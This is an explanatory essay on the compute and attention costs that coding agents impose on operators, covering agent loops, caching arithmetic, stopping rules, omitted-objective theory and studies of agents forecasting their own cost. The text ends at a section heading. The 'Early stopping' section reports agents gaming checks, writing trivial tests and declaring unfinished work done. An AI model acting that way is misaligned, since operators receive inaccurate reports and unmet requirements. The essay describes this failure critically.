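# How coding agents spend their operators' attention and compute

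## What a coding agent does and what each step costs its operator

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop that reads files, edits code and executes commands until it reports the task as done or something stops it. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features, write tests and configure their machines. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the task, answers the agent's questions and pays for the run.

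A coding agent uses its operator's compute and attention. Each run uses tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers bill), money and machine time. The agent's prompts, questions, notifications and output for review also take up a person's time and break their concentration. The agent usually works toward a condition it can check, such as a passing test, and that condition normally doesn't include how much compute or attention the agent uses.

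### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through its harness, the software around it that runs its commands, feeds back results and enforces limits. Anthropic uses the word this way when it calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, adds the operating system as a third layer. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks that step against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs the process, so nothing changes on the disk until the harness acts.

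Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle as OpenAI built it:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, some facts about the environment (the current folder, for instance) and the operator's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in response.
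3. The response is either a message to the operator or a tool call, meaning a request that the harness do something, such as run a command or open a file.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which responds again.
6. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. Control then returns to the operator.

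Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this with the request to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first asks the harness to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. Next it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth response is a sentence of plain text, so the loop stops. Anthropic calls each round trip a turn, which makes this a run of four turns, three with tool calls and a last one without. (OpenAI's engineers use "turn" for everything between a person's message and the final answer, a span that can contain hundreds of tool calls.)

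Under the stopping condition in step 6, a run ends when the model makes no further tool calls, whether or not the work is right. The harness can also impose limits. Anthropic's development kit lets operators cap the number of tool-using turns and the spend in dollars, but neither cap is set by default. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks, but warns that open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase" can run long and recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production.

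### Why long runs are expensive

The model retains nothing between calls, so everything it needs to take into account must be in its context, the full text that the harness sends with each call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the harness therefore re-sends the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result each time.

Suppose that each turn adds k tokens. The first call then sends k tokens, the second 2k, and the nth nk, so that a run of n turns reads

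k(1 + 2 + … + n) = k · n(n + 1)/2

input tokens in total. With k = 2,000, that is 2.55 million tokens at 50 turns and 10.1 million at 100. Twice the turns means almost four times the reading. The value of k is realistic: Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, in *TraceLab*, found average growth of roughly 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step in real use of Claude Code and Codex. The formula is slightly kind to the agent, since it leaves out the opening instructions and tool descriptions, which add their own length to every call.

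Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. The provider stores the processed form of a request for a short time and charges less for that part if the next request begins with exactly the same text. This suits agents well because new material is added to the end of their history and the rest stays the same. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of ordinary input and $20 per million of output. Writing new text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

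With caching, every turn writes its k new tokens once and reads all the earlier ones. If w is the price of writing a token and r the price of reading one, the input side of the bill comes to

w · kn + r · k · n(n − 1)/2.

For k = 2,000 and the Opus 5.5 prices, that gives the following.

| Turns | Input tokens | Bill without caching | Cache writes | Cache reads | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
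| 50 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $0.50 | $0.49 | $0.99 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $1.00 | $1.98 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $160.80 | $2.00 | $7.96 | $9.96 |

Output adds little by comparison. At 200 tokens a turn, near the median that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 100 turns of output cost 40 cents.

Caching cuts the bill for 100 turns by more than 90%, but the bill still has a quadratic term, with a smaller coefficient, because the provider charges for each cached token every time a call reads it. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear rather than quadratic, which is a fair description of how much text the model has to process afresh, but not of what the operator is charged. In the table, cache reads overtake cache writes just after turn 50. Input costs one cent on the first turn and five cents on the hundredth, even if the hundredth turn only repeats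 the first.

The coefficient also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 has a base input price of $5 and charges a tenth of that for a cache read, so the same 100 turns would cost $6.20, four fifths of it for cache reads. exe.dev, which develops the coding agent Shelley, plotted the cost of one ordinary conversation and found that cache reads made up 87% of the $12.93 total.

exe.dev's post corrects the usual description of this cost as "quadratic in tokens". Strictly, it grows with the number of tokens times the number of calls. Some harnesses, Shelley included, refuse to return a large file in one go, and exe.dev now considers this a mistake: the agent will read the whole file anyway, and five calls each carry the history along where one would have done. Fewer calls are cheaper, then, other things being equal. Other things often aren't, because each call brings back a test result or an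 error message, and an agent that skips them to save money can go a long way in the wrong direction.

The savings from caching are also easy to lose. The match has to be exact, so a change near the beginning of the request makes the provider reprocess everything after it. Switching models mid-run has this effect. On most of Anthropic's models, changing how much reasoning the model applies does too. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex missed the cache because it listed some of its tools in a different order from one request to the next. Some companies route requests through their own gateway, and Anthropic warns that if the gateway strips out the markers that request caching, the entire history is billed as uncached input on every turn. That would raise the cost of the 100-turn run from $3 to $40.

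An agent can also lose its cache by waiting too long between calls. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives entries a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use. An agent that calls the model every half minute keeps its cache, but the cache can expire while the agent waits for a person to reply. At turn 100 the context holds 200,000 tokens. If the agent then waits ten minutes for an answer, the next call has to write all of them to the cache again, which costs about a dollar instead of the five cents it would have cost after a quick answer. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses in their trace fell in the gap before a person's next message. Stopping to ask a busy operator a question can therefore make the agent's run more expensive, in addition to taking the operator's attention.

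Harnesses can also reduce the number of tokens read through compaction, which replaces a long history with a short summary. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length. If a harness compacted the history after 50 turns and the summary's length were negligible, the model would read 5.1 million tokens over 100 turns instead of 10.1 million. With regular compaction, the total would grow in proportion to the number of turns. However, producing the summary takes a model call that reads the whole history, and the agent then works from what the summary kept.

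### How a run takes a person's attention

The most visible demand on the operator's attention is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before the harness carries it out. How often it appears depends on settings. In Anthropic's development kit, the operator can approve some tools in advance, block others, and choose a mode that allows file edits without asking while other commands still follow the default rules. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output. It then typically reports that it could not proceed or tries a different approach, which may also need approval.

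Agents also ask questions. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for asking the user one, and the closing message of a Codex run may be a follow-up question instead of a result. UT Austin rightly counts asking clarifying questions among the agent's responsibilities, because the operator often knows things that the files don't contain. If the agent guesses wrong when it should have asked, the operator discovers the mistake later and has to order the work again.

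Notifications need little or no response from the operator, but a message that a run has finished or is waiting can still interrupt other work.

People tend to forget system dialogs when they think about agents. A single request can start many processes (the UT Austin slides show one that launches six), and any of them may try to access something the operating system protects, such as a stored password. The system then shows the operator a dialog. Approving commands in advance in the harness doesn't prevent this, because the dialog comes from the operating system.

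The last step is review. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes how a small task usually goes. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that appears to work. The person then checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. The UT Austin slides divide review into two decisions. Before any edits, the operator judges whether the plan is the right change to make. Before accepting the result, the operator reads the diff (the list of changed lines) together with test output or other evidence that the change worked. People get the first decision wrong when they skim a plan that sounds confident, and the second when they accept a result because they liked the plan. Review takes the most effort of any step here, and an operator worn down by approvals and questions is likely to do it worse.

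### Two constructed examples

Two invented cases show how the costs come apart.

In the first, an operator asks an agent to make a failing test pass and goes into a meeting. The test fails because it needs a database server that nobody has started on that machine, so no edit to the code will help. The agent edits the code, runs the test, reads the error and edits again. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens and takes about 35 seconds. After 100 turns, or nearly an hour, the run has cost around $3.40 at Opus 5.5 prices with caching working properly, and the test still fails. Part of the problem is that the agent didn't interrupt anyone, because one question about the server would have settled the matter in the first few minutes.

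The second operator's computer keeps showing a system dialog that asks whether a background program may use a stored password. The operator asks an agent to make it stop. The agent changes a setting, then checks the change by starting the background program and looking in the system log to see whether the dialog has appeared. It has, and it stays on the operator's screen until the operator dismisses it. The agent tries another setting and triggers the dialog again. Twelve attempts at three turns each take 36 turns and only about 60 cents of input, but they also interrupt the operator twelve times with the dialog the agent was asked to stop. It is reasonable for the agent to check its changes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as one of the three phases of an agent's work, after gathering context and taking action, but in this case every check also takes the operator's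 attention.

The passing test and the absent dialog are local objectives, the immediate conditions that the agents work to satisfy. The agent sees whether these conditions are met, while the operator also sees the bill and the lost hour. The $3.40 and the twelve dismissals are unmodelled costs, which the operator bears but which are missing from the agent's objective, its observations, or both.

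## Why a cost left out of the objective tends to grow

Let V be what a finished task is worth to the operator, and let S equal 1 if the run finishes it and 0 otherwise. The run uses T tokens at an average price of p and interrupts a person I times, at a cost of a each time. The operator's utility is then

U = V·S − p·T − a·I.

The agent's sole objective is S. It can't be certain of achieving S, so it maximizes the probability of success, and tokens and interruptions count only as ways to raise that probability.

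The price a is the harder of the two to estimate. If a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour loses five minutes to a question, the question costs $5. The formula assigns the same cost to every interruption, although one during concentrated work probably costs more than one between tasks.

### When another attempt is worth making

Suppose the agent has failed n − 1 times and the next attempt would succeed with probability qₙ. The attempt costs c, tokens and attention included. On average it brings the operator qₙV, so it is worth making only while

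qₙ · V > c.

The cost of earlier attempts doesn't appear because an operator who has spent $9 on failed attempts has lost the $9 whatever happens next. The failures matter only as evidence about qₙ.

In this example, a fix is worth $40, each attempt costs $3 in tokens, and successive attempts have a 30%, 15%, 8% and 4% chance of success. The last three columns of each row in the table describe a plan to make up to that row's number of attempts, stopping at the first success.

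| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected gain | Chance of a fix by then | Net value at $3 an attempt | Net value at $8 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $12.00 | 30.0% | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | 15% | $6.00 | 40.5% | $11.10 | $2.60 |
| 3 | 8% | $3.20 | 45.3% | $11.22 | −$0.26 |
| 4 | 4% | $1.60 | 47.4% | $10.45 | −$3.76 |

At $3 an attempt, the operator stops after three, and the third barely covers its cost. If each attempt also takes $5 of attention, perhaps because somebody has to dismiss a dialog, the cost rises to $8 and the operator stops after one. An operator who forgot to count the attention would allow three attempts and turn an expected gain of $4 into a small loss.

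An agent that pursues success alone has no reason to stop before it finds a fix. The fourth attempt in the table raises the chance of a fix from 45.3% to 47.4%, and the fifth raises it further. If the chances kept halving, unlimited attempts would bring the total to about 49.5%, and in the other half of cases the cost would have no upper limit.

The fixed price of $3 per attempt understates the cost of long runs. Suppose each attempt takes 100 turns of 2,000 tokens, all in one session. At the cached Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, input costs $2.98 for the first attempt and $6.98 for the second, because the agent re-reads everything from the first attempt during the second. The second attempt is worth $6 on average, so the operator would stop after one even without counting the attention it takes. Starting a new session for each attempt keeps the price near $3, but the agent loses what it learned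 from the failure.

### Why the chances fall, and why one step is enough

When it is unclear whether the agent can fix a bug at all, an operator should expect the chance of success to fall with each failed attempt. Suppose there is a 46% chance that the agent can fix the bug, and that if it can, each attempt works 65% of the time. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.46 × 0.65, or 30%. Each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't fix the bug, so by Bayes' rule the chance of success falls to 15%, 6% and then 2% on the next three attempts.

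A failed attempt can also do damage of its own by leaving misleading material in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with a success chance of p₀ for the first attempt and p₁ for every later one, which makes the chance of success within K attempts

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Here the chance of success changes once, after the first failure, and then stays constant. The operator therefore stops after the first failure if p₁V is below c, and otherwise keeps trying until something works. That seems too optimistic for a bug that may be unfixable, because the operator learns nothing even from a fiftieth failure.

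The rule compares stopping only with the next attempt, but it doesn't miss later gains as long as the chance of success never rises and the cost never falls. The value of any plan is the sum, over its attempts, of the probability of reaching each attempt times (qₙV − c). Once one term is negative, all later terms are too, so no later attempt can make up the loss.

Ferguson's *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from a course on optimal stopping, gives the general result that looking one step ahead is optimal in a monotone problem with a finite number of stages. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) mentions a related finding by Hammar and colleagues (2026), who treated a model's repeated revision of its own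 answer as a stopping problem and found a threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

The argument fails if the chance of success can rise between attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance but produces a log that raises the second attempt's chance to 50%. An operator who looks only one step ahead sees $2 of expected gain for $3 and stops, although the two attempts together are worth about $15. Ferguson shows that the one-step comparison errs only by stopping too early, so continuing is right whenever the next attempt's expected gain exceeds its cost. An operator who applies the comparison strictly will therefore sometimes stop an agent just before an attempt that would have improved its later chances.

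### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the general form of this trade-off around 1990, for programs that must decide how long to think before acting. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computing. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts. An agent performs a computation in this sense when it attempts a fix or reads a log. The value of reading a log includes the benefit of the later attempt it makes possible, because the definition counts the steps that follow.

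That foresight makes the quantity hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the calculation as intractable in general and notes that a common shortcut is to value each computation as though deliberation would end immediately afterwards. This is the one-step rule again, so it also tends to stop deliberation too soon.

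*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models and describes the cost of computation as usually time or energy. Someone has to set that cost. If it is zero, the value of a computation can't fall below zero, because a rational agent can always ignore the result, so the condition for ceasing to compute and acting might never be met. The theory also has no separate term for another person's time, so a designer who wants an agent to ask fewer questions has to add one.

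Training can also leave reasoning length out of the objective. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models rewarded only for a correct final answer. In their formal model, a problem needs K successful moves, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and longer reasoning carries no penalty. They claim that no policy with a finite expected length is then optimal.

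This claim is too strong as stated. A policy that keeps trying until the Kth success and then stops is certain to succeed, and it takes a finite number of attempts on average, K/p. The conclusion does hold if the model can't detect when it has done enough, because another attempt then always adds a little to the chance of being right. A coding agent with a test it can pass has a stopping point even if its objective doesn't penalize further attempts. An agent told to "improve this codebase" has no stopping point, and neither does one whose test can't pass.

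Zhai and colleagues also measured the surplus on two sets of mathematics problems. They cut off four models' reasoning after each step, forced an answer, and recorded when the answer was first correct. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point. I read these figures as an upper bound on waste, because a model may be able to solve an easy problem without most of its written reasoning, and a later step that checks an answer is useful if the model has not yet established that the answer is right. When a different model had to answer from the same partial reasoning, the surplus fell to between 31% and 60%.

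### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it is harmful to optimise an objective that leaves something out. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a shared constraint means that beyond a certain point, more of one attribute requires less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot changes the world step by step until that objective is as high as possible.

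Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the process would not have settled.

The lower bound may be tolerable, so reaching it is not always a disaster. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually push the person down to it if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, along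 with some technical conditions, are sufficient for this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

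For a coding agent, the attributes are progress on the task, the operator's remaining money and the operator's undisturbed time. Some of the theorem's assumptions fit this case better than others.

| Assumption | Does a coding agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something the operator values | Yes, both money and attention |
| The attributes compete for shared resources | Yes, as long as tokens or questions improve the odds |
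| The objective always rewards a further increase | Not if it is a test that passes or fails; more nearly if the task is open-ended |
| Optimisation continues as far as it can go | No, the model can stop at any turn |
| Omitted attributes can fall very far | It depends on the limits set in the harness |
| The objective stays fixed | Yes in an unattended run, less so if the operator steps in |

So the unlimited loss in the second theorem doesn't carry over, but the reasoning behind the first does. Nothing in the agent's objective counts against spending a dollar of the operator's money for a slightly better chance of success. The model also leaves out spending that brings no progress at all, such as the 100 turns that the agent without a database server spent editing code.

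One proposed remedy is to have the robot leave every attribute omitted from the objective unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Taken literally, this would forbid a coding agent to use any tokens, so a workable version has to allow limited spending. In the model, a spending cap raises the lower bound on the operator's money but does not change the bound on their attention.

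The other remedy is interaction, in which the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then changes the objective or switches the robot off. If the robot might waste resources for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it is efficient, meaning it gives up omitted attributes only to gain on those in the objective, the person can guarantee improvement by always including the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining the two remedies converges on the best possible state.

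In the model, interaction uses no resources. But every check-in with a coding agent takes some of the operator's attention, which is one of the attributes left out of the objective. An operator who checks every five minutes keeps the compute bill under control but gets little else done that afternoon.

### Externalities

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who chose the activity. A factory owner who doesn't pay for the damage from smoke produces too much of it, and the textbook remedy is a tax equal to that damage. A coding agent's token bill and interruptions look similar, since the agent decides on them and the operator bears them.

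The comparison is imperfect because a tax works through the factory owner's desire to keep the money, and an agent has no money and no reason to want any. A charge influences an agent only if training or instructions make it part of the agent's objective, or if the harness halts the run when the budget runs out. Recording the price of each call in a log that the agent doesn't read does not change its behavior.

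An ordinary externality can also arise inside the operator's organisation. The developer who starts a run may not pay for its tokens, and the colleague who reviews the result may have had no say in the run or its budget. A developer with free tokens and little time would choose long unattended runs even if the agent were perfectly obedient. Some of an agent's apparent waste of tokens and reviewers' time may therefore reflect the instructions of a developer who didn't have to supply either.

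### Pricing one cost moves the burden

Tokens and questions are partial substitutes. Both can provide information that the agent lacks, so a limit on one makes the other more attractive.

Suppose an agent needs to know which database version a project uses. It could read some files, using 20 cents of compute, or ask the operator, using $5 worth of their attention. If the agent has a tight token cap and questions don't count against it, asking is the better choice for the agent, even though it uses $5 worth of the operator's attention to save 20 cents of compute.

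A ban on questions has the opposite effect. In the case of the missing server, a $5 question would have made a $40 fix possible. An agent that isn't allowed to ask keeps guessing and delivers nothing, even with a larger budget.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent with two separate penalties, one for handing a problem to someone else and one for working a step longer. If the penalty for working longer is zero, the agent never has a reason to ask before the final step, because it can always ask later and may learn something in the meantime. If the penalty for handing off is zero and the helper is nearly always right, the agent has no reason to try anything itself. Sensible behaviour between these extremes, including a rule for when to ask a person, requires both penalties.

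Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties move their effort toward the ones their employer can measure, as Wang and Huang recount in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). One reason is that duties can be substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as effort on one raising the marginal cost of effort on another. For a coding agent under a token cap, every file it reads leaves fewer tokens for testing. If the operator limits both tokens and questions, the agent can still put less effort into the work itself, and the operator then spends more time reviewing it.

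### Objections

Present agents are not strict maximisers, though much of the argument so far has assumed they are. A model often stops by itself after a few failures, and it may follow an instruction to be economical. Wang and Huang reply that an agent need only behave as if it were maximising something. In their model, the agent can also give some weight to the operator's priorities. The weight on anything the evaluation covers is a blend of the evaluation's weight and the operator's, so it can be too high or too low. Everything else gets only 1 − λ times the operator's weight, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour.

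To apply this to the stopping rule, suppose the evaluation values a finished task exactly as the operator does. The agent then continues while qₙV exceeds (1 − λ)c. For the $40 fix at $3 an attempt, if the chances keep halving, an agent that gives the operator's costs half their weight makes four attempts where the operator wanted three, and one that gives them a tenth of their weight makes six. The agent continues indefinitely only if it gives those costs no weight. The objection therefore weakens the conclusion considerably but does not reverse it, because an agent with partial concern for cost still overspends moderately.

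Wang and Huang's theorem gives limited support here because it fixes the total amount of effort. It predicts that an agent divides its effort badly, but not how long the agent works. Their "as if" defence also depends on whether their model predicts behaviour. They suggest testing this by varying budgets and prices and checking whether the agent's token use remains consistent with some single objective. Fan and colleagues (2026), cited in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, found that reasoning models respond only weakly to the point values of questions when dividing a shared token budget among them, which suggests that real models fit the theory loosely. Such a model may use too many tokens on a worthless task and too few on a valuable one, and showing it a price may not help much.

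Another objection is that the harness may be at fault rather than the model, and often it is. Cache misses and limits on reading large files raise the bill without any change in the model's objective. The dialogs in the second constructed example came from the operating system. Fixing problems like these lowers c and is probably the easiest saving available.

But they don't give the agent a reason to stop. If better caching halves the price of an attempt from $3 to $1.50, the operator in the example now wants four attempts, but an agent that ignores cost would still make all of them. The harness could stop it by comparing qₙV with c before each attempt or by enforcing a limit, so it makes sense to treat the objective as a property of the whole system. Russell and Wefald took a similar view when they defined bounded optimality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts their definition, under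 which an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its architecture allows. By that standard, a model that ignores cost is acceptable if the harness accounts for it.

### Early stopping

The most serious objection comes from agents that do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests an evaluator will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and declares the task done as soon as they pass, leaving edge cases untested and the actual requirement unmet. Fu cites a similar example from DeepMind, in which an agent wrote a test that checked only whether an empty list produces an empty list, then wrote a function that always returns an empty list. Anthropic calls the wider habit of stopping prematurely and cutting corners "agentic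 laziness".

Fu distinguishes this failure from cheating because the agent doesn't tamper with the tests or exploit a loophole. It stops once it judges the work good enough to pass. Fu finds that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, but says its cause is still unclear. This is one practitioner's account and gives no rate, so it establishes that the failure exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

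In the utility formula, the agent has replaced S with an easier condition of its own. Suppose a fix worth $40 to the operator meets that condition after one attempt but has only a 60% chance of handling the cases the operator cares about, and another $3 of testing and repair would raise that chance to 75%. The operator would pay for the extra work, since it is worth $6, but the agent stops because it has already met its own condition.

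An omitted cost therefore grows only when the local objective is hard to satisfy. When the objective is easy, the run ends early and uses fewer resources than the operator would gladly have spent. The objective omits the cost in both cases, but adding it helps only with the long runs. It gives an agent that already stops too soon another reason to stop, unless the operator also improves the test. Fu reports that a crude forced loop, which makes the agent continue after it declares itself finished, reduces early stopping considerably. The loop also uses compute on extra rounds when the work really was finished.

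## What an agent can and cannot observe of these costs

A cost can fail to affect an agent's behaviour for three reasons. The figure may never reach the model's context (an input gap). The agent may have the relevant facts but be unable to estimate what it has spent or will spend (an estimation gap). Or it may have an accurate figure but not act on it, because nothing in training made the figure matter (a training gap).

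In all three cases the operator sees an agent that keeps going, so telling the cases apart requires an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

| Gap | Test | Result that points to this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Put the current figure in the agent's context | The agent's answers about the cost improve, and so do its decisions |
| Estimation | Give the agent the raw facts and ask for a total or a forecast | The agent gets it wrong, while a separate program does better from the same facts |
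| Training | Check that the agent can report the figure, then vary it | The agent's decisions hardly change until someone trains it with a price on the cost |

The test for a training gap can mislead, because an agent may also ignore a cost figure when it lacks another skill needed to act on it. A careful experiment therefore includes a version of the task that requires the same skill but involves no cost.

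### Tokens

Providers report token counts with each response, but the counts go to the harness, and the model sees them only if the harness copies them into the context. The harness can easily show the agent its past token use this way. Future use is harder to show because it can't be measured in advance.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forecast their own token use. They ran eight models in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with their code and tests. The agent could first explore the repository and run existing tests, but was told not to write a fix. It then forecast its input and output tokens for each phase of work and stated its confidence. The prompt included a worked example that ended in a forecast of 1,268,500 tokens. Each model made three forecasts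 per task.

The best correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which explains about 15% of the variance. Input tokens were harder to forecast than output tokens for every model except Kimi K2, whose input correlation was 0.38. All eight models also underestimated token use, especially for input, where their forecasts stayed in a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions.

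The worked example didn't cause the low guesses. When Bai and colleagues removed it, most models no longer followed the instruction to estimate. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, guessed even lower, and the correlations between their guesses and actual token use fell to 0.12–0.21. Random variation between runs only partly explains the weak correlations, since the study averaged actual token use over four runs of each task.

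Forecasting a task's cost also used tokens. Sonnet 3.7's and Sonnet 4's forecasts cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much as the task and were moderately good.

The input forecasts are probably low because the agent counts what it will read only once, although each later call reads it again. An agent that opens 40,000 tokens of files and then makes 30 more calls adds 1.2 million tokens of input. These cost only 24 cents at the cached Opus 5.5 price, so even a large error in the token forecast can be tolerable in dollars.

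*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions of its own token use with those of a small forecaster built from decision trees and trained on past runs. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the average error before a run began was 152,000 tokens for the model and 144,000 for the forecaster, so the model was nearly as good. During the run, when both could use the record so far, the average errors in predicting the remaining tokens were 126,000 for the model and 80,000 for the forecaster. The model had the facts by then, which suggests that its difficulty was in estimating from them, although the forecaster also had the advantage of training on other runs.

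The model was also overconfident. Before repeated runs of a smaller set of tasks, it gave ranges meant to contain the true total 90% of the time, but they did so only 52.7% of the time. The trained forecaster's ranges were about twice as wide and contained the total 82.0% of the time. To decide whether a job will fit its budget, an agent needs a realistic upper estimate more than an accurate central one.

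### Predicting the cost with a trial run

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran an experiment instead of asking the agent. It used five SWE-bench tasks and one model, Kimi K3. Each task had twelve descriptions, ranging from raw test output to a full specification. The agent worked from each description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

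The predictor splits the logarithm of a run's cost into two parts:

log cost = level of the task + effect of the description and effort.

It learns the second part, the effect of the settings, from four tasks. It then finds the level of the fifth task from one cheap trial run, or probe, by subtracting the learned effect of the probe's settings from the logarithm of the probe's cost. In the experiment, a run cost an average of about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum effort. If a low-effort probe costs 11 cents, the same task at maximum effort should therefore cost around 53 cents, ignoring differences between descriptions. Smékal found that a forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of settings, so a cautious operator would set aside about a dollar.

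Without a probe, the median error was 161%. One probe reduced it to 36% and ten reduced it to 25%. The correlation with the cost of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

That looks far better than the 0.39 from self-prediction, but the comparison overstates the probe's advantage. The probe result covers five tasks rather than 500, and the probe is a real attempt at the task whose cost it predicts. The agent solved four of the five tasks in at least 98% of runs, so the probe would probably have finished the job, and the operator would no longer have needed the forecast. The method makes more sense for a job that runs every night, or for choosing between settings before a large batch, than for a one-off bug.

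### Time

Even if an agent could count its tokens, it couldn't tell from the count how long a run had taken. *Timely Machine* (2026) expresses the duration of a run as the time the model spends generating plus the time its tools take. Two runs with the same token count can differ in duration by an hour if one of them waits for a slow test suite.

Even generation time depends on things the model can't observe. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. A model's training data includes a lot about how long tasks take people, and a harness can supply the current time, but the model has no direct access to its own speed.

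Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated the durations, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one labelled harder was quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. On multi-step tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. After one ten-minute task, GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 30 seconds.

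*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Models could relate token counts to clock time when judging how long a dialogue lasted, and they shortened their answers when users expressed urgency, though the ability varied with model size and reasoning. This is compatible with the earlier result if models can roughly estimate how long text takes but are poor at estimating how fast they produce it.

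*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested current agents in the harnesses people use: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. It collected forecasts for 222 tasks and compared them with separate runs that had no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
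| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |

Most forecasts of time were too high. Models thus tend to overestimate how long they will take and underestimate how many tokens they will use, so general optimism about their own work cannot explain both errors.

The same study tested whether agents misjudge time because they lack information or because they estimate poorly. After agents had finished 23 tasks, the researchers asked them how long the work had taken and varied the evidence they could use. With an elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. With the ordinary transcript, they stayed close, because tool results and logs contain timestamps and durations. When the researchers removed those cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the errors of the other two reached about 2.6. Most of the increase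 for Sol and Astra came from short science questions, and without these their errors were 1.7 and 1.4. This condition also removed the model's hidden reasoning, so the lost timestamps may not account for the whole increase. For past time, though, the agents' main problem is plainly missing information, and a working harness already supplies much of what they need.

### When the agent has the figure and ignores it

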